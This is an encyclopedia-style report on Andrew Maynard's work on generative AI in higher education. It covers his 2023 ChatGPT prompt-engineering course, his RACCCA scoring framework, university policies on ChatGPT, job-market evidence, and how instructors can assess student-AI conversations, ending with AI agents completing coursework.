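# Andrew Maynard on generative AI in higher education and teaching with ChatGPT

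## Andrew Maynard and the arrival of ChatGPT in universities

Andrew Maynard is a professor at Arizona State University (ASU) who studies how societies handle new technologies. In summer 2023 he taught one of the first university courses on writing instructions for the chatbot ChatGPT. He has since written about how universities should teach and assess students who use generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Maynard thinks universities should teach students to use these tools well rather than try to keep them out. Schools and universities were arguing over that choice within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

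### From aerosol physics to AI

Maynard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a physics degree from Birmingham, two years as a management trainee at a water company, and a 1992 Cambridge doctorate on collecting and analysing ultrafine aerosol particles (very small airborne particles). He then worked on workplace safety for thirteen years, first at the UK's Health and Safety Executive and from 2000 at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, where he came to lead the aerosols research team.

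Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, turned this specialism into a policy question because companies were making such materials while toxicologists knew little about their effects on the body. In his most cited paper, a 2008 pilot study, Maynard and nine co-authors found that carbon nanotubes placed in the abdominal cavity of mice had asbestos-like effects. From 2005 to 2010 he was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, and he testified on nanotechnology to committees of the US House of Representatives in 2006, 2007 and 2008.

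After five years at the University of Michigan, Maynard joined ASU's School for the Future of Innovation in Society in 2015 as professor of advanced technology transitions. He uses that phrase to mean how a society moves from disruption by a powerful technology to living well with it. He also works on what he calls "risk innovation", an approach to social risks that the usual methods of risk assessment leave out. Arizona State University's staff profile, *Andrew Maynard*, still listed him in that school in June 2026. By September, Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Andrew Maynard* listed him as a professor at Thunderbird, which is also part of ASU.

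Maynard's background is unusual for someone who writes about teaching. He has long experience of technologies that arrive before anyone has worked out the rules for them, and of explaining risk to the public. He has done much less research on how people learn. Only a few of his peer-reviewed papers touch on education, and most are about particles, nanomaterials and risk. His views on ChatGPT in universities are therefore mainly those of a practising teacher and a scholar of technology.

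He publishes many of them in *The Future of Being Human*, a weekly newsletter he started in 2023 that has more than 4,700 subscribers. It shares its name with an ASU initiative he has directed since 2022. In October 2024 he and Sean Leahy launched a podcast, *Modem Futura*, on technology, society and the future. He also sat on two ASU committees on AI in 2024 and 2025, one advisory and one on ethics.

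### What ChatGPT does, and why it troubled universities

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by OpenAI. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text a user gives the chatbot to get a response is called a prompt. If a student asks for 200 words on the causes of the First World War, the model calculates which words are likely to follow that prompt, adds a word or part of a word, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

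Nothing in that loop checks a sentence against the facts. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at ASU, told the university's student newspaper in July 2023 that the systems generate text resembling what people have written on the web, and that this resemblance does not make it factual (The State Press, *How ASU and its faculty are cracking down on dishonest uses*, 2023). As a result, early users soon encountered confident errors and references to works that did not exist. Later versions of ChatGPT can search the web, but ASU still tells its students to check facts and sources for themselves.

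The more immediate problem for teachers was that conventional plagiarism software searches for passages that match existing writing, and an essay generated by ChatGPT mostly has none. The same newspaper cited a survey by the website BestColleges in which more than one in five students reported using AI on assignments or tests that spring.

Academic integrity means honesty in academic work, including not presenting work as one's own when it is not. Universities had written their rules to deal with copying from other people, so it was reasonable to ask whether those rules applied to chatbots. The International Baccalaureate (IB), which sets school examinations, decided that they did. It declined to ban AI software, calling a ban an ineffective way to deal with innovation, but it does not count anything the software produces as the student's own work. Students must credit the software in the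 text and in the bibliography, as they would a quotation. Under the IB's mark schemes, an essay made up mostly of quotations earns few marks or none, so a student who openly submits an essay written entirely by ChatGPT will score poorly despite being honest about its source.

AI literacy means knowing how AI tools work and fail, how to use them well, and when not to use them. A student can follow every disclosure rule and still have very little of it. For example, a student might correctly cite ChatGPT for a claim that it made up.

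### The early bans and their reversals

New York City's public schools, the largest school district in the United States, restricted ChatGPT soon after its release. Education Week (2023) reported that Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked the site. Some districts blocked it for students but not for teachers. Gecker (2023), in *'It's coming, whether we want it to or not'*, reported that many educators wanted time to evaluate the chatbot but conceded that students could easily get around a block.

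New York changed course in May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, the city's schools chancellor, Banks, called the early caution justified but said that fear had led the district to overlook what the technology could do for students and teachers. Banks also described the measure more precisely than most news coverage had. The district had put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites, alongside YouTube and Netflix, and any school could ask for access.

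In Paris, the university Sciences Po announced a ban on ChatGPT on 27 January 2023, with penalties as severe as exclusion from French higher education. The rule quoted in Reuters' *Top French university bans use of ChatGPT to prevent plagiarism* (2023) was milder than the headline. Students could not use the software for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", and there was an exception for supervised use in a course. The university did not specify how it would track use. Université Paris 1's *University Codes of Conduct in the Use of ChatGPT* (2023) includes a quiz question on whether Sciences Po forbids ChatGPT under all circumstances, and the correct answer is "false".

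Hong Kong's universities tried several rules at once. In February 2023 the University of Hong Kong temporarily barred students from using AI tools in coursework, assessments and classes, and said it would treat suspected violations as plagiarism, according to South China Morning Post's *University of Hong Kong temporarily bans students from using ChatGPT*. By late March the city had three different policies, which Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong Education University approves use of ChatGPT in coursework* (2023) set side by side:

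- The University of Hong Kong and the Chinese University of Hong Kong prohibited AI tools unless a course instructor said otherwise.
- The University of Science and Technology left the decision to individual teaching staff.
- The Education University allowed the tools in assignments if students declared the use and reflected on it in writing.

The University of Hong Kong dropped its ban on 3 August. Ian Holliday, its vice-president for teaching and learning, told RTHK (*HKU drops ban on students using AI tools*, 2023) that in February the university had lacked the policies to ensure that the use of ChatGPT was fair to all students, and that a staff trial had since shown that fair use was possible.

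These reversals are weak evidence that permission works better. Banks and Holliday explained why a stopgap had served its purpose, but neither offered figures on what students learned with or without the tools. The episode does support the narrower point that a block on a school network does little to stop a student with a phone.

### Ban, restriction and permission

People used the word "ban" for all of these measures, and much of the later argument about AI in universities depends on distinguishing them. Arizona State University's *Syllabus and Policies for Generative AI* is a convenient guide to the differences and gives instructors three model syllabus statements to choose from.

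A **ban** prohibits generative AI in all graded work, including brainstorming and early drafts. Under a **restriction**, students may use AI, or are even expected to, on certain assignments, and the instructor explains how to use it for them. Any other use in the course is a violation. Under open **permission**, AI use is generally welcome throughout the course, but students must disclose it to the instructor. The instructor will assume that work without a disclosure involved no AI, so failing to disclose AI use breaks the rules.

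Permission in this sense comes with a duty to disclose. Some teachers went further. Inside Higher Ed reported in July 2023 that Diane Gayeski at Ithaca College and Ethan Mollick at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School both required students to use ChatGPT in their coursework.

It also matters who makes the rule. A university-wide ban takes the decision away from the person who designed the assignment, while a ban in one course is that person's own decision about what the exercise is for. On these definitions, hardly any of the famous bans of early 2023 were complete. Sciences Po's rule, read literally, came close to permitting use with disclosure. New York's rule limited access through school systems. The University of Hong Kong's rule was the closest to a complete ban, but instructors could lift it.

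Maynard's remarks that summer were directed at outright bans. He told The State Press that banning ChatGPT would take away "the ability for students to learn in a much richer environment", and that graduates would need to know how to use it at work. This is a reasonable objection to a university-wide ban, but a much weaker one to a writing course that excludes AI from its essays while students learn to use it in another class.

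### ASU's policy and its agreement with OpenAI

ASU had 145,655 students in fall 2023, according to Jones (2024) in *Incorporating AI in Higher Education*. In July 2023 it had no settled policy on generative AI, but it treated unauthorised use as a breach of academic integrity and dealt with incidents case by case. By September it had guidelines that left the decision to academic units and faculty, an approach that a student columnist in The State Press (2023) praised for its flexibility.

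That is still broadly the position. Arizona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resources and Guidelines*, written for one of its colleges, asks faculty to decide whether students may use AI and to state the rule in the syllabus and assignment instructions. Students may not know what is allowed if an instructor gives no rule, and at least one ASU school has set a default for such cases. Its *SST Generative AI Policy 2026 For Students* (2026) lets students use AI if they disclose it.

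Leaving so much to the parts of a university leads to inconsistent advice. The same college guidelines warn that AI detection tools are unreliable and that suspicion alone is not enough for a formal investigation. Yet Arizona State University's *Detecting the Non-Allowable Use of Generative AI* (2024), a tip sheet for engineering faculty, suggests giving a student's work to ChatGPT and asking whether a student or an AI appears to have written it.

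The university's leadership has been more consistently enthusiastic. On 18 January 2024 ASU announced that it had become the first higher education institution to collaborate with OpenAI. The agreement gave it ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organisations that better protects users' data. According to ASU News' *A new collaboration with OpenAI charts the future of AI* (2024), faculty and staff could propose projects from February on student success, research, and the running of the university. Field (2024), in *OpenAI announces first partnership with a university*, reported that the partnership had been at least six months in the making, so work on it had begun by about the time Maynard was first teaching his course. ASU also planned to build a personalised AI tutor and to teach prompt engineering, the subject of Maynard's course, more broadly.

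Later in 2024 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities that Arizona State University (ASU) had helped to inform. By then ASU counted more than 200 projects using ChatGPT Enterprise, though that figure doesn't measure whether students learned more. ASU students now get ChatGPT Edu free, under terms that bar OpenAI from training its models on their data. ASU's *AI in the classroom* tells faculty that students may decline to create an account, and names CreateAI Builder, the university's own platform, as the alternative.

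Maynard teaches at Arizona State University (ASU), which has publicly committed to making AI work in education and has a commercial partner, OpenAI, that shares this interest. When the agreement was announced, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, spoke of "expanding ChatGPT's impact in higher education". This doesn't make Maynard's arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from outside ASU as well. An article from ASU's computing school also acknowledges dissent within the university, where faculty and students have warned that generative AI could erode the ability to think independently, which is a large part of what a university is supposed to teach.

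### Maynard's work on the subject, 2023–2026

- **April to August 2023:** Maynard (2023), in *Basic Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT*, drafts the syllabus for a one-credit online course, and teaches it that summer. A public version, Maynard, in *AI Foundations*, later appears on the online course platform Coursera.
- **March 2024:** In the newsletter, Maynard publishes "What should we be teaching students now to prepare them for the future?" and, a week later, "Are we putting our undergrads in playpens when they need playgrounds?"
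- **May 2024:** "Is GenAI in education more of a Blackberry or iPhone?"
- **August 2025:** Three posts on teaching and assessment appear in successive weeks: "The Scared Witless Educator's Guide to Surviving ChatGPT GPT-5", "Stop asking students 'Show Me Your Prompt!'" and "Using AI to Assess Student-AI Conversations". A podcast episode with Punya Mishra on AI agents in education follows.
- **October 2025:** The scheduled launch of *AI and the Art of Being Human*, a book written with Jeffrey Abbott.
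- **By June 2026:** A free guide for university instructors and other educators who want to teach from the book.

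## The 2023 course on writing prompts for ChatGPT

### How Maynard made the course

Maynard began planning the course in April 2023 and was teaching it by July. He started by asking ChatGPT for an outline. Inside Higher Ed reported that other faculty then commented on the content and a graduate student tested the course by working through all of it. The World Economic Forum's short video *This professor asked ChatGPT to design a university course. Here's what happened* covers the chatbot's role, though people contributed more to the course than the title suggests.

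Three months is quick for a university, but Maynard called the pace "the opposite of too fast". He worried that the material would be out of date by the time he taught it.

The one-credit online course, FIS 394, had no prerequisites. Its 72 students had six and a half weeks to complete it, and Maynard expected them to work four to seven hours a week. They had to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, which gave them access to OpenAI's GPT-4.

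In the syllabus, Maynard defined prompt engineering as "the art and skill of crafting, optimizing, and employing every-day language" to get accurate and valuable results from LLMs and chatbots in a wide range of situations. His students only had to write ordinary sentences, although some people also use the term for part of the work of building a language model. Maynard explained that wording matters because a good prompt supplies enough context to turn a question into a passage that the model can complete. Naming the reader and the purpose, rather than only a topic, changes which continuation is likely.

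In *New ChatGPT course at ASU gives students a competitive edge*, an ASU News interview published before teaching began, Maynard explained why he created the course. He said that students in every major urgently needed prompt-writing skills and some evidence that they had them, and that ASU had no course on the basics of using ChatGPT. He expected the chatbot to change nearly every job that involves writing, analysis or handling information. He also thought that anyone who could speak and write could learn to write prompts, and that students of languages, the humanities and the social sciences might be particularly well suited to it. The course title included the word "engineering" because employers were using it.

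Jules White at Vanderbilt University was also teaching people to write prompts. White's course, Prompt Engineering for ChatGPT, had gone up on Coursera in May, and more than 76,000 people, mostly professionals, had taken it by July. White was preparing a 60-place undergraduate class on generative AI as well.

### The six modules

The fullest account of the teaching is Maynard's draft syllabus of 14 April 2023, and details may have changed before the summer. Each of the six modules was worth 100 points, though the assignments listed for two of them add up to only 95, evidently because the draft was unfinished. Maynard kept the detailed instructions on the course website and put no sample prompts in the syllabus, so the prompts quoted below were invented for this report as illustrations.

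Module 1 covered how LLMs work and where they fail. Students played with ChatGPT, researched language models on their own, and then did an exercise on errors and bias that, Maynard admitted, "only scratches the surface". They finished with a short reflection on ChatGPT's limitations and how to keep those limitations from affecting their work. Teaching this before technique makes sense, because a student who first learns to get polished answers may be slower to doubt them.

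Module 2 covered writing and refining a single prompt. Ambiguity reduction means ruling out readings that the user doesn't intend. "Tell me about mercury" could refer to a planet, a metal or a Roman god. "Explain why the planet Mercury has almost no atmosphere, for a reader who has never studied physics" limits the subject to the planet and sets the level of the answer.

**Constraint-based prompting** sets limits on the response, such as its length, its format or what it should leave out. A hospital manager might ask for "five interview questions for a nurse, each under 20 words, none answerable with yes or no". The manager can quickly check whether the questions meet those limits, but checking whether they are "good" is much harder.

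**Comparative prompting** asks for several options and a ranking, as in "Suggest four titles for a public talk on water shortages in Phoenix. Rank them by how clearly each one states the subject, and give your reasons." If the prompt doesn't state a criterion, the user can't tell what the ranking is based on. Even if it does, the ranking is generated text like the titles, so the user still has to decide whether to accept it.

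In Module 3, students wrote templates, which are reusable prompts with blanks to fill in. A simple template is "Explain [concept] to [reader] using an example from [field]." Students then "trained" ChatGPT to use a template, so that they could type only the new details each time. Training here means giving the chatbot instructions within a conversation, which doesn't alter the underlying model.

A **multi-step template** guides ChatGPT through a sequence of steps. A template for interview practice might have the chatbot ask which job the user wants, pose one question at a time, wait for each answer, name one strength and one weakness in it, and after five questions suggest what to practise next. Writing a template mostly involves deciding the order of the steps and when the chatbot should stop and wait. ChatGPT administered the quiz at the end of the module.

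Module 4 covered evaluating responses, which the next part of this section describes in detail. In Module 5, students looked for new uses of LLMs and experimented with creative prompts of their own. Maynard told them not to rely on ChatGPT to research new developments, because these would not be in its training data.

The final module dealt with social consequences, including misinformation, privacy, effects on employment and the ethics of developing these systems. Students discussed responsible innovation and an ethical dilemma with ChatGPT. It was slightly odd to use OpenAI's product to discuss the risks of such products, but doing so gave students a chance to apply what they had learned about bias in Module 1.

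The last exercise asked each student to write a personal set of Principles of Responsible Prompt Engineering. A student might resolve never to paste another person's medical details into a chatbot, or never to repeat a statistic from one without finding its source. Maynard said he wanted students to apply their principles, but the course had no later assignment that could show whether they did.

The course covered more than writing prompts. About 250 of the 600 points were for judging ChatGPT's output and its effects, through Modules 4 and 6, the error exercise and the reflection in Module 1. Students submitted screenshots, critiques and recorded summaries to show that they had completed assignments, and they could not use ChatGPT for some exercises.

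### Scoring a response with RACCCA

Maynard's evaluation framework, RACCCA, has six criteria: relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity, coherence and appropriateness. A relevant response answers the user's question, an accurate one makes true claims, and a complete one leaves out nothing important. A clear response is easy for the intended reader to follow, a coherent one has parts that fit together well, and an appropriate one suits the occasion in tone and content.

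Students learned to judge responses on these criteria and then to score them numerically. They used the scores to compare different versions of a prompt. If a response scored low for completeness, for instance, a student could add the missing topic to the prompt and try again.

Suppose, in an example not taken from Maynard, that a laboratory manager wants a short notice telling new students what to do if acid splashes on their skin, and gets one response from each of two prompts. Response A is well organised and covers almost everything, but it tells students to neutralise the acid with baking soda before rinsing, which is bad advice because they should rinse at once with plenty of running water. Response B gets the first aid right, but it includes irrelevant advice on storing acids and leaves out whom to tell about the accident. The manager scores each response from 1 to 5.

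| Criterion | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Completeness | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Coherence | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Appropriateness | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **24** | **+1** |

Response A wins by a point because its small advantages on four criteria outweigh a large deficit in accuracy, even though its accuracy error is the one most likely to hurt someone. A plain total counts a point of clarity the same as a point of accuracy, and few people would accept that trade in a safety notice.

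Giving accuracy more weight changes the result. If accuracy counts *w* times and everything else counts once, A scores 23 + 2*w* and B scores 19 + 5*w*, so B wins whenever *w* is greater than 4/3. With double weight, B wins by 29 to 27. More simply, the manager could reject any notice that scores below 4 for accuracy before adding up the scores. Neither rule would make much sense for someone who wants ideas for a short story. Maynard wanted students to develop metrics suited to their own uses, and the syllabus doesn't require a plain total, so they could use weights or minimums.

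Scoring accuracy is a harder problem, which no choice of weights can solve. A reader can judge clarity from the page, but judging accuracy takes knowledge of the subject or a check against another source. A manager who believed the advice about baking soda would give A full marks for accuracy and a total of 28. RACCCA is still useful as a reminder to check whether a response is true.

### Later versions and the missing evidence on learning

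ASU soon sold a shorter version to the public through CareerCatalyst, its range of courses for working people. According to ASU News' *Professionals can get a boost through ASU CareerCatalyst*, this version took two hours, cost $49, and kept the templates and RACCCA. ASU's current two-hour course, *Prompt Engineering*, costs $199 and still uses RACCCA, though its page doesn't name Maynard. Cintana's *ASU courses for faculty & staff* also lists a prompt engineering course available to ASU's partner universities.

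The Coursera version has reached far more people than the original class. In October 2025, Maynard's course had 13,779 enrolments and a rating of 4.1 out of 5 from 80 reviews. By March 2026 the rating was 4.2 from 90 reviews, according to Coursera's *Learner Reviews & Feedback for AI Foundations*. In June 2026 the course had 15,527 enrolments and 92 reviews, of which 61% gave five stars and 11% gave one. The average calculated from that breakdown is about 4.1.

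The enrolment figure doesn't show how many people finished the course, and only about one in 170 of those enrolled left a review. The course is also small compared with Vanderbilt's competing course, which has 4.8 stars from 7,560 ratings, according to Coursera's *Learner Reviews & Feedback for Prompt Engineering for ChatGPT*.

The written comments on Coursera are more mixed than the average suggests. Several learners called the course thin, with videos of five minutes or less, a page or two of reading, and assignments graded by other learners. One described its lesson, to be precise and avoid general prompts, as common sense, but thought the longer version on Maynard's own website was much better. Another praised RACCCA as a critical thinking tool for checking the results of a session. The complaints are weak evidence about the 2023 class, because they concern a version that takes six or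 seven hours by Coursera's estimate, while the 2023 class had several times as much work and an instructor in the discussion forum.

Neither ASU nor Maynard appears to have published any measure of what students learned in any version of the course. The 2023 students earned grades, but grades alone wouldn't distinguish what the course taught them from what they learned by using ChatGPT all summer. A fair test would give the same tasks to people who had taken the course and people who had only practised with ChatGPT for as long, and have graders score the results without knowing who was in which group.

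Maynard gave his own impression of the summer course in a post titled "If you're obsessed with ChatGPT's accuracy, you're missing the point", which he pointed readers to in *A quick update, with lots of AI stuff and some exciting events*, a newsletter from autumn 2023. He described himself there as optimistic about what text-based generative AI could do for learning, as long as debate did not get stuck on conventional ideas of what AI should do.

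A more recent course, *Future Rising at Work with Andrew Maynard*, uses AI to help professionals practise anticipating change and leading through uncertainty, with exercises and simulations. CodeSignal (2025), a company that sells skills tests and training, launched the course in June 2025. It is based on Maynard's book *Future Rising*. In an August 2025 post on Future of Being Human, Maynard called it an "AI-assisted professional development course" and wrote that CodeSignal's approach had intrigued him. CodeSignal's announcement contains no results from learners either.

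### The forecast about jobs

Maynard predicted in the 2023 interview that over the next 12 months, graduates with "demonstrable proficiency" in ChatGPT would have an increasing advantage when they applied for jobs. ASU News, citing *Fortune*, added that some prompt engineers were earning six-figure salaries.

Prompt engineering has not lasted well as a job in its own right. In March 2024, within Maynard's 12 months, *IEEE Spectrum* declared it dead and advised readers of its print edition not to start a career in it. Two and a half years later, Januschewsky (2026) reviewed studies, AI companies' documents and job data in *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?* and concluded that the job title and some of the old tricks were dead but the skill behind them was not. ASU's own $199 course is consistent with this, since the careers listed on its page, content strategist and copywriter, are existing jobs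 where prompting might help.

Januschewsky thinks the surviving skill is now called context engineering, which means choosing everything a model sees while it works, including the prompt, documents, tools and earlier conversation. *Why context engineering is AI's next hiring challenge* (Hitchcock, 2026) calls it the real skills gap in AI hiring. Both views are practitioners' opinions, not experiments on how much careful prompting improves the output of late-2026 models.

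The 2023 course's practice in rewording prompts has probably lost some of its value, because stronger models interpret vague questions better. Stating constraints should remain useful, because no model can account for a word limit, an intended reader or an employer's house rules without getting that information from somewhere. Checking the answer matters at least as much as before, particularly when people give models longer tasks.

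The evidence better supports Maynard's expectation that demand would spread across professions. In Singapore, about 60% of the 2025 job postings that mentioned AI were for roles outside technology, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026). Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, listed "Everybody now needs to AI" among the main findings of a report on hiring, much of it at technology companies. In a World Economic Forum report covered in webindia123's *AI literacy emerges as top workplace skill* (2026), 82% of employers expected demand for AI literacy to rise by 2032.

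The Singapore figure, however, is a share of only the postings that mention AI, and most jobs are outside technology to begin with. In Indian data from the recruitment site Naukri, AI skills appeared in 15.4% of technology job descriptions in 2026 but in only 1.59% of the rest, according to The Pioneer's *AI skill demand rises over 17-fold in technology jobs, says report* (2026). The share outside technology was 0.26% in 2020, so it has grown about sixfold but is still only about one job description in 63. If those figures are any guide, a history or marketing graduate could apply for a lot of jobs before finding one that lists AI skills, though an employer may well value those skills without listing them.

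Basic AI skills also seem to be getting less scarce. Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff, published a workforce report in October. According to Walla's *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים. עכשיו המעסיקים כבר רוצים משהו אחר* (2026) (roughly, "Everyone learned to write prompts. Now employers want something else"), the report found that demand for basic AI skills in job advertisements had fallen 25% within months, while demand for people who could really work with AI had risen sharply. An introductory certificate is worth less once most applicants could earn one. Maynard's other version of the claim, that applicants without competence in ChatGPT would be at "a competitive disadvantage", may therefore hold up better than the promise of an advantage.

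None of these figures tests the forecast directly. They date from after the 12 months had passed, they mostly count "AI skills" of every kind, and none compares graduates who had proof of prompting skill with similar graduates who had none. Naukri found higher median salaries among people with AI skills, both inside and outside IT, but these people may have earned more anyway. The fastest growth in AI hiring was among professionals with 13 to 16 years of experience, whereas Maynard had new graduates in mind.

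## Academic integrity and the evidence that a student has learned

### The rules of the 2023 course

Maynard reversed the usual default on AI in the draft syllabus for his prompt-writing course, telling students to use ChatGPT "in as creative a way as you can imagine" unless an exercise explicitly prohibited it. Students who used it or a similar chatbot in an exercise that prohibited it would lose points. The grading scheme also included XE, a failing grade for academic dishonesty, but the draft doesn't explain when breaking an AI rule would lead to an XE instead of lost points.

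The clearest prohibition was in Module 1, which ended with a 100-to-200-word reflection on ChatGPT's limitations that students had to write without the chatbot. Module 5 had a looser limit on using ChatGPT for research, and students could still use it to think about how to look for new developments. The syllabus stated no such limit for a longer reflection in Module 2.

Keeping ChatGPT out of the first reflection made sense, because a chatbot can write a fluent paragraph about its own limitations, and a student who submitted one would have shown no understanding of them. But Maynard could do little to enforce the rule. Detection tools are unreliable, and 200 words written at home give an instructor very little evidence of who wrote them. The rule depended mostly on students' honesty and on the honour code that the syllabus included in the orientation.

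For most other work, Maynard asked for proof that students had done it. A screenshot shows that a conversation took place and part of what it contained, but not who was typing, what the student left out, or whether the student read the reply. A screenshot may be enough for an exercise meant only to get people to try a technique.

A student's written critique of a ChatGPT session can show more of what they learned. If the student writes that ChatGPT invented a court case and explains how they found out, the instructor has something specific to check. A comment such as "The answer was good but could have been more detailed" would fit almost any conversation. But ChatGPT can also write the critique if the student pastes in the session and asks for one.

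Audio and video summaries let the instructor hear or see the student explain the work. A student who talks informally about what went wrong and gets the details right has probably understood the work. But a student can also read from a script, and the instructor can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

Students could have faked any of this in 2023 without much difficulty, but it would have taken effort. For a 20-point exercise in a one-credit course, faking it might have taken as long as doing the work.

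### Three posts from August 2025

Maynard returned to the subject two years later, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5. On 10 August he posted his "Scared Witless Educator's Guide" for teachers panicking about every student having access to one of the most powerful AIs ever made. He called it a "slightly tongue in cheek but also deadly serious" plan for the new academic year. Tech & Learning's *GPT-5 Has Launched* was calmer, and told teachers that most people seemed to regard the model as a routine upgrade. Either way, teachers whose essay assignments GPT-4 could already complete had much the same problem.

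On 13 August Maynard shared a web page titled "My AI Prompt", for students whose instructors ask to see the prompt they used. Four days later, he wrote in the summary of "Stop asking students 'Show Me Your Prompt!'" that educators need to move beyond the idea that showing the original prompt is useful.

If the prompt isn't enough to show what a student has learned, someone has to read the rest of the conversation. In "Using AI to Assess Student-AI Conversations", posted on 24 August, Maynard asked whether ChatGPT could do this and extract useful insights about learning from "long and meandering conversations between learners and AI". He described the project as developing a prompt or tool for "messy" conversations. Its stated aim was insight into learning, which is a different task from detecting cheating.

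### Two students with the same prompt

One argument for Maynard's conclusion about prompts is that a prompt only opens a conversation. The same prompt can produce different answers, and the student might then accept the answer, check it, argue with it or throw it away. Most of the thinking that a teacher wants to grade happens when the student responds to the answer, so two students can hand in identical prompts after learning very different amounts.

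Suppose Dana and Luis both ask ChatGPT to explain the causes of the Great Depression in 300 words, and both get an answer that begins with the Smoot–Hawley tariff as the trigger. Luis pastes this answer into an essay. Dana notices that the tariff became law in June 1930, after the slump had begun, and asks how it could have been the cause. In the revised answer, the tariff may have made the Depression worse, and Dana checks this in a textbook.

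An instructor can tell the students apart immediately from the full conversations, but not from the prompts alone. The instructor might also be able to tell from the essays, because Luis's gets the order of events wrong.

Prompts still have some value as evidence, though the argument works as a warning against relying on them. "Write a 1,500-word essay in the style of a second-year student" is a fairly good indication of what a student meant to hand over to the machine. University at Albany's *Make the most of prompt writing* gives the example of a sociology student who asks the chatbot for questions about an article, one at a time, that get harder or easier depending on the answers. Submitting that prompt would show that the student had a sensible plan for studying, but not that they answered any of the questions. In a course like Maynard's, writing prompts is also part of the skill the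 instructor teaches.

Prompts can also matter a good deal when students stop at the first answer. A Times Higher Education article describes a creativity class in which comparing four finished ideas made it clear that they were neither creative nor original. The teachers concluded that the ideas came from prompts, although they acknowledged that they couldn't tell how much their students had used AI.

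### Prompt logs and annotated transcripts

Some teachers already ask for more than the opening prompt. Another article in Times Higher Education recommends that students submit a log of their prompts with each assignment and reflect on how the prompts changed in response to the AI's answers. The instructor grades both the final work and the thinking behind the prompts. Of Dana's and Luis's logs, only Dana's would contain the question about the tariff's date. But if the log leaves out ChatGPT's replies, the instructor can't see whether Dana was responding to a real error.

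The same article calls for a verification step in every prompt, such as asking for sources and for flaws in the explanation. This safeguard is limited because the same model produces both the explanation and the list of flaws, so someone still has to check the sources.

In *Stop Skimming Chats, Start Annotating Them*, Kentz argues for whole transcripts with the student's comments added. Kentz says that students become anxious and hide their AI use when teachers collect chats only to catch dishonesty, and that teachers should treat a chat as they would a rough draft or lab notes. *Why Students Should Annotate Their ChatGPT Chats*, which credits Kentz, also proposes that students annotate a chat as they would any other text.

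The annotations matter because students do a lot of thinking that they never type into the chat. If Dana had doubted the first answer and gone straight to the textbook, the transcript would have looked exactly like Luis's, with one prompt and one reply. Dana could have shown the difference by noting beside the reply that the tariff came too late to start the slump.

Grading transcripts fairly is harder. In *What Student AI Logs Reveal About Learning*, Potkalitsky describes one student who writes long philosophical messages and another who prefers two-sentence exchanges. A teacher who took length as a sign of effort would favour the first student, regardless of what each had learned.

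Logs and transcripts are compatible with Maynard's position, since he objects to relying on the original prompt and both include more than that. But if each of the 72 students in the 2023 course had submitted one 25-message conversation, the instructor would have had 1,800 messages to read, which explains the interest in automating the job. 4TU.CEE, a Dutch centre for engineering education, planned to try automated analysis of chat logs in university courses in 2024–25, with students helping to improve the criteria.

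### The Sydney study of 500 conversations

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Sydney analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations between students and AI. Of these, 400 came from optional chatbots that instructors in biochemistry, medical science and data science courses had set up to guide students with questions and hints. The other 100 came from *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025), a public collection from an AI course where students could use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework.

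GPT-5 scored each student message on whether the student was exploring the subject or looking for a solution. It also scored how conversational each exchange was, for example by whether students followed up on earlier answers.

| Share of conversations | Guided chatbots | Unrestricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly answer-seeking | 66.5% | 92.0% |
| Mixed | 18.0% | 6.0% |
| Mainly exploratory | 15.5% | 2.0% |
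| Highly conversational | 47.5% | 58.0% |

As the last row shows, students with the unrestricted assistant had livelier conversations but explored less, so a lot of back-and-forth in a graded transcript is a poor sign of learning. The length of a conversation also depends on the chatbot. Students in one biochemistry course used two chatbots, one after the other. Conversations averaged 9 messages with the one that would give an answer when pressed, and 14.5 with the stricter one, which kept asking questions until students showed that they understood.

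The gap between 66.5% and 92% doesn't show that restrictions make students more curious, because the two groups also took different subjects at different universities, and either difference could have contributed. Students who seek answers may still be learning. The medical science chatbot had the lowest score for exploration, but it was built for practice with past exam questions, and students were using it as intended. Kobler and colleagues didn't measure learning, and all the courses were in science or technology. Still, it is discouraging that most conversations looked more like Luis's than Dana's even when instructors had built the chatbot to encourage exploration.

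The study is also relevant to Maynard's question about whether ChatGPT can read these conversations. GPT-5 judged whether the student was exploring or seeking answers. Its judgement exactly matched that of a human rater in 72% of cases when it took a conversation one exchange at a time, but in only 19% when it read the whole conversation at once. Two human raters matched each other in 59% of cases on a smaller sample. A tool for long, messy conversations should therefore work through them one exchange at a time.

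GPT-5 did much worse at identifying homework. In the medical science course, it flagged 72% of conversations as related to assignments, while human raters flagged 7%. If the human raters were right, at least 65 of every 72 GPT-5 flags were wrong. Kobler and colleagues warned that errors like these may make automated systems practically useless for policing academic integrity. Newer models may do better, but an instructor would need evidence of that before accusing a student based on a model's output.

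### When an agent does the coursework

The strongest objection to grading conversations is that the student may not have taken part in them. An AI agent can carry out a task of many steps by itself, for instance by operating a web browser. In *Agentic AI*, Mishra (2026) reported that Caroline Kurban, a fellow podcaster, had tested Comet, an agent made by Perplexity. Comet finished a 60-hour Coursera course in under 30 minutes and did very well on all the assignments and assessments. In BAM Radio Network's *Cheating?* (2026), the episode about that test, an educator described how a student could leave an entire course to an agent and go back to playing video games.

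An agent that can do this can also talk to a chatbot. It could ask about the Depression, object to the date of the tariff, request a correction and annotate the result. Luis could then submit a transcript that he hasn't read but that is as good as Dana's.

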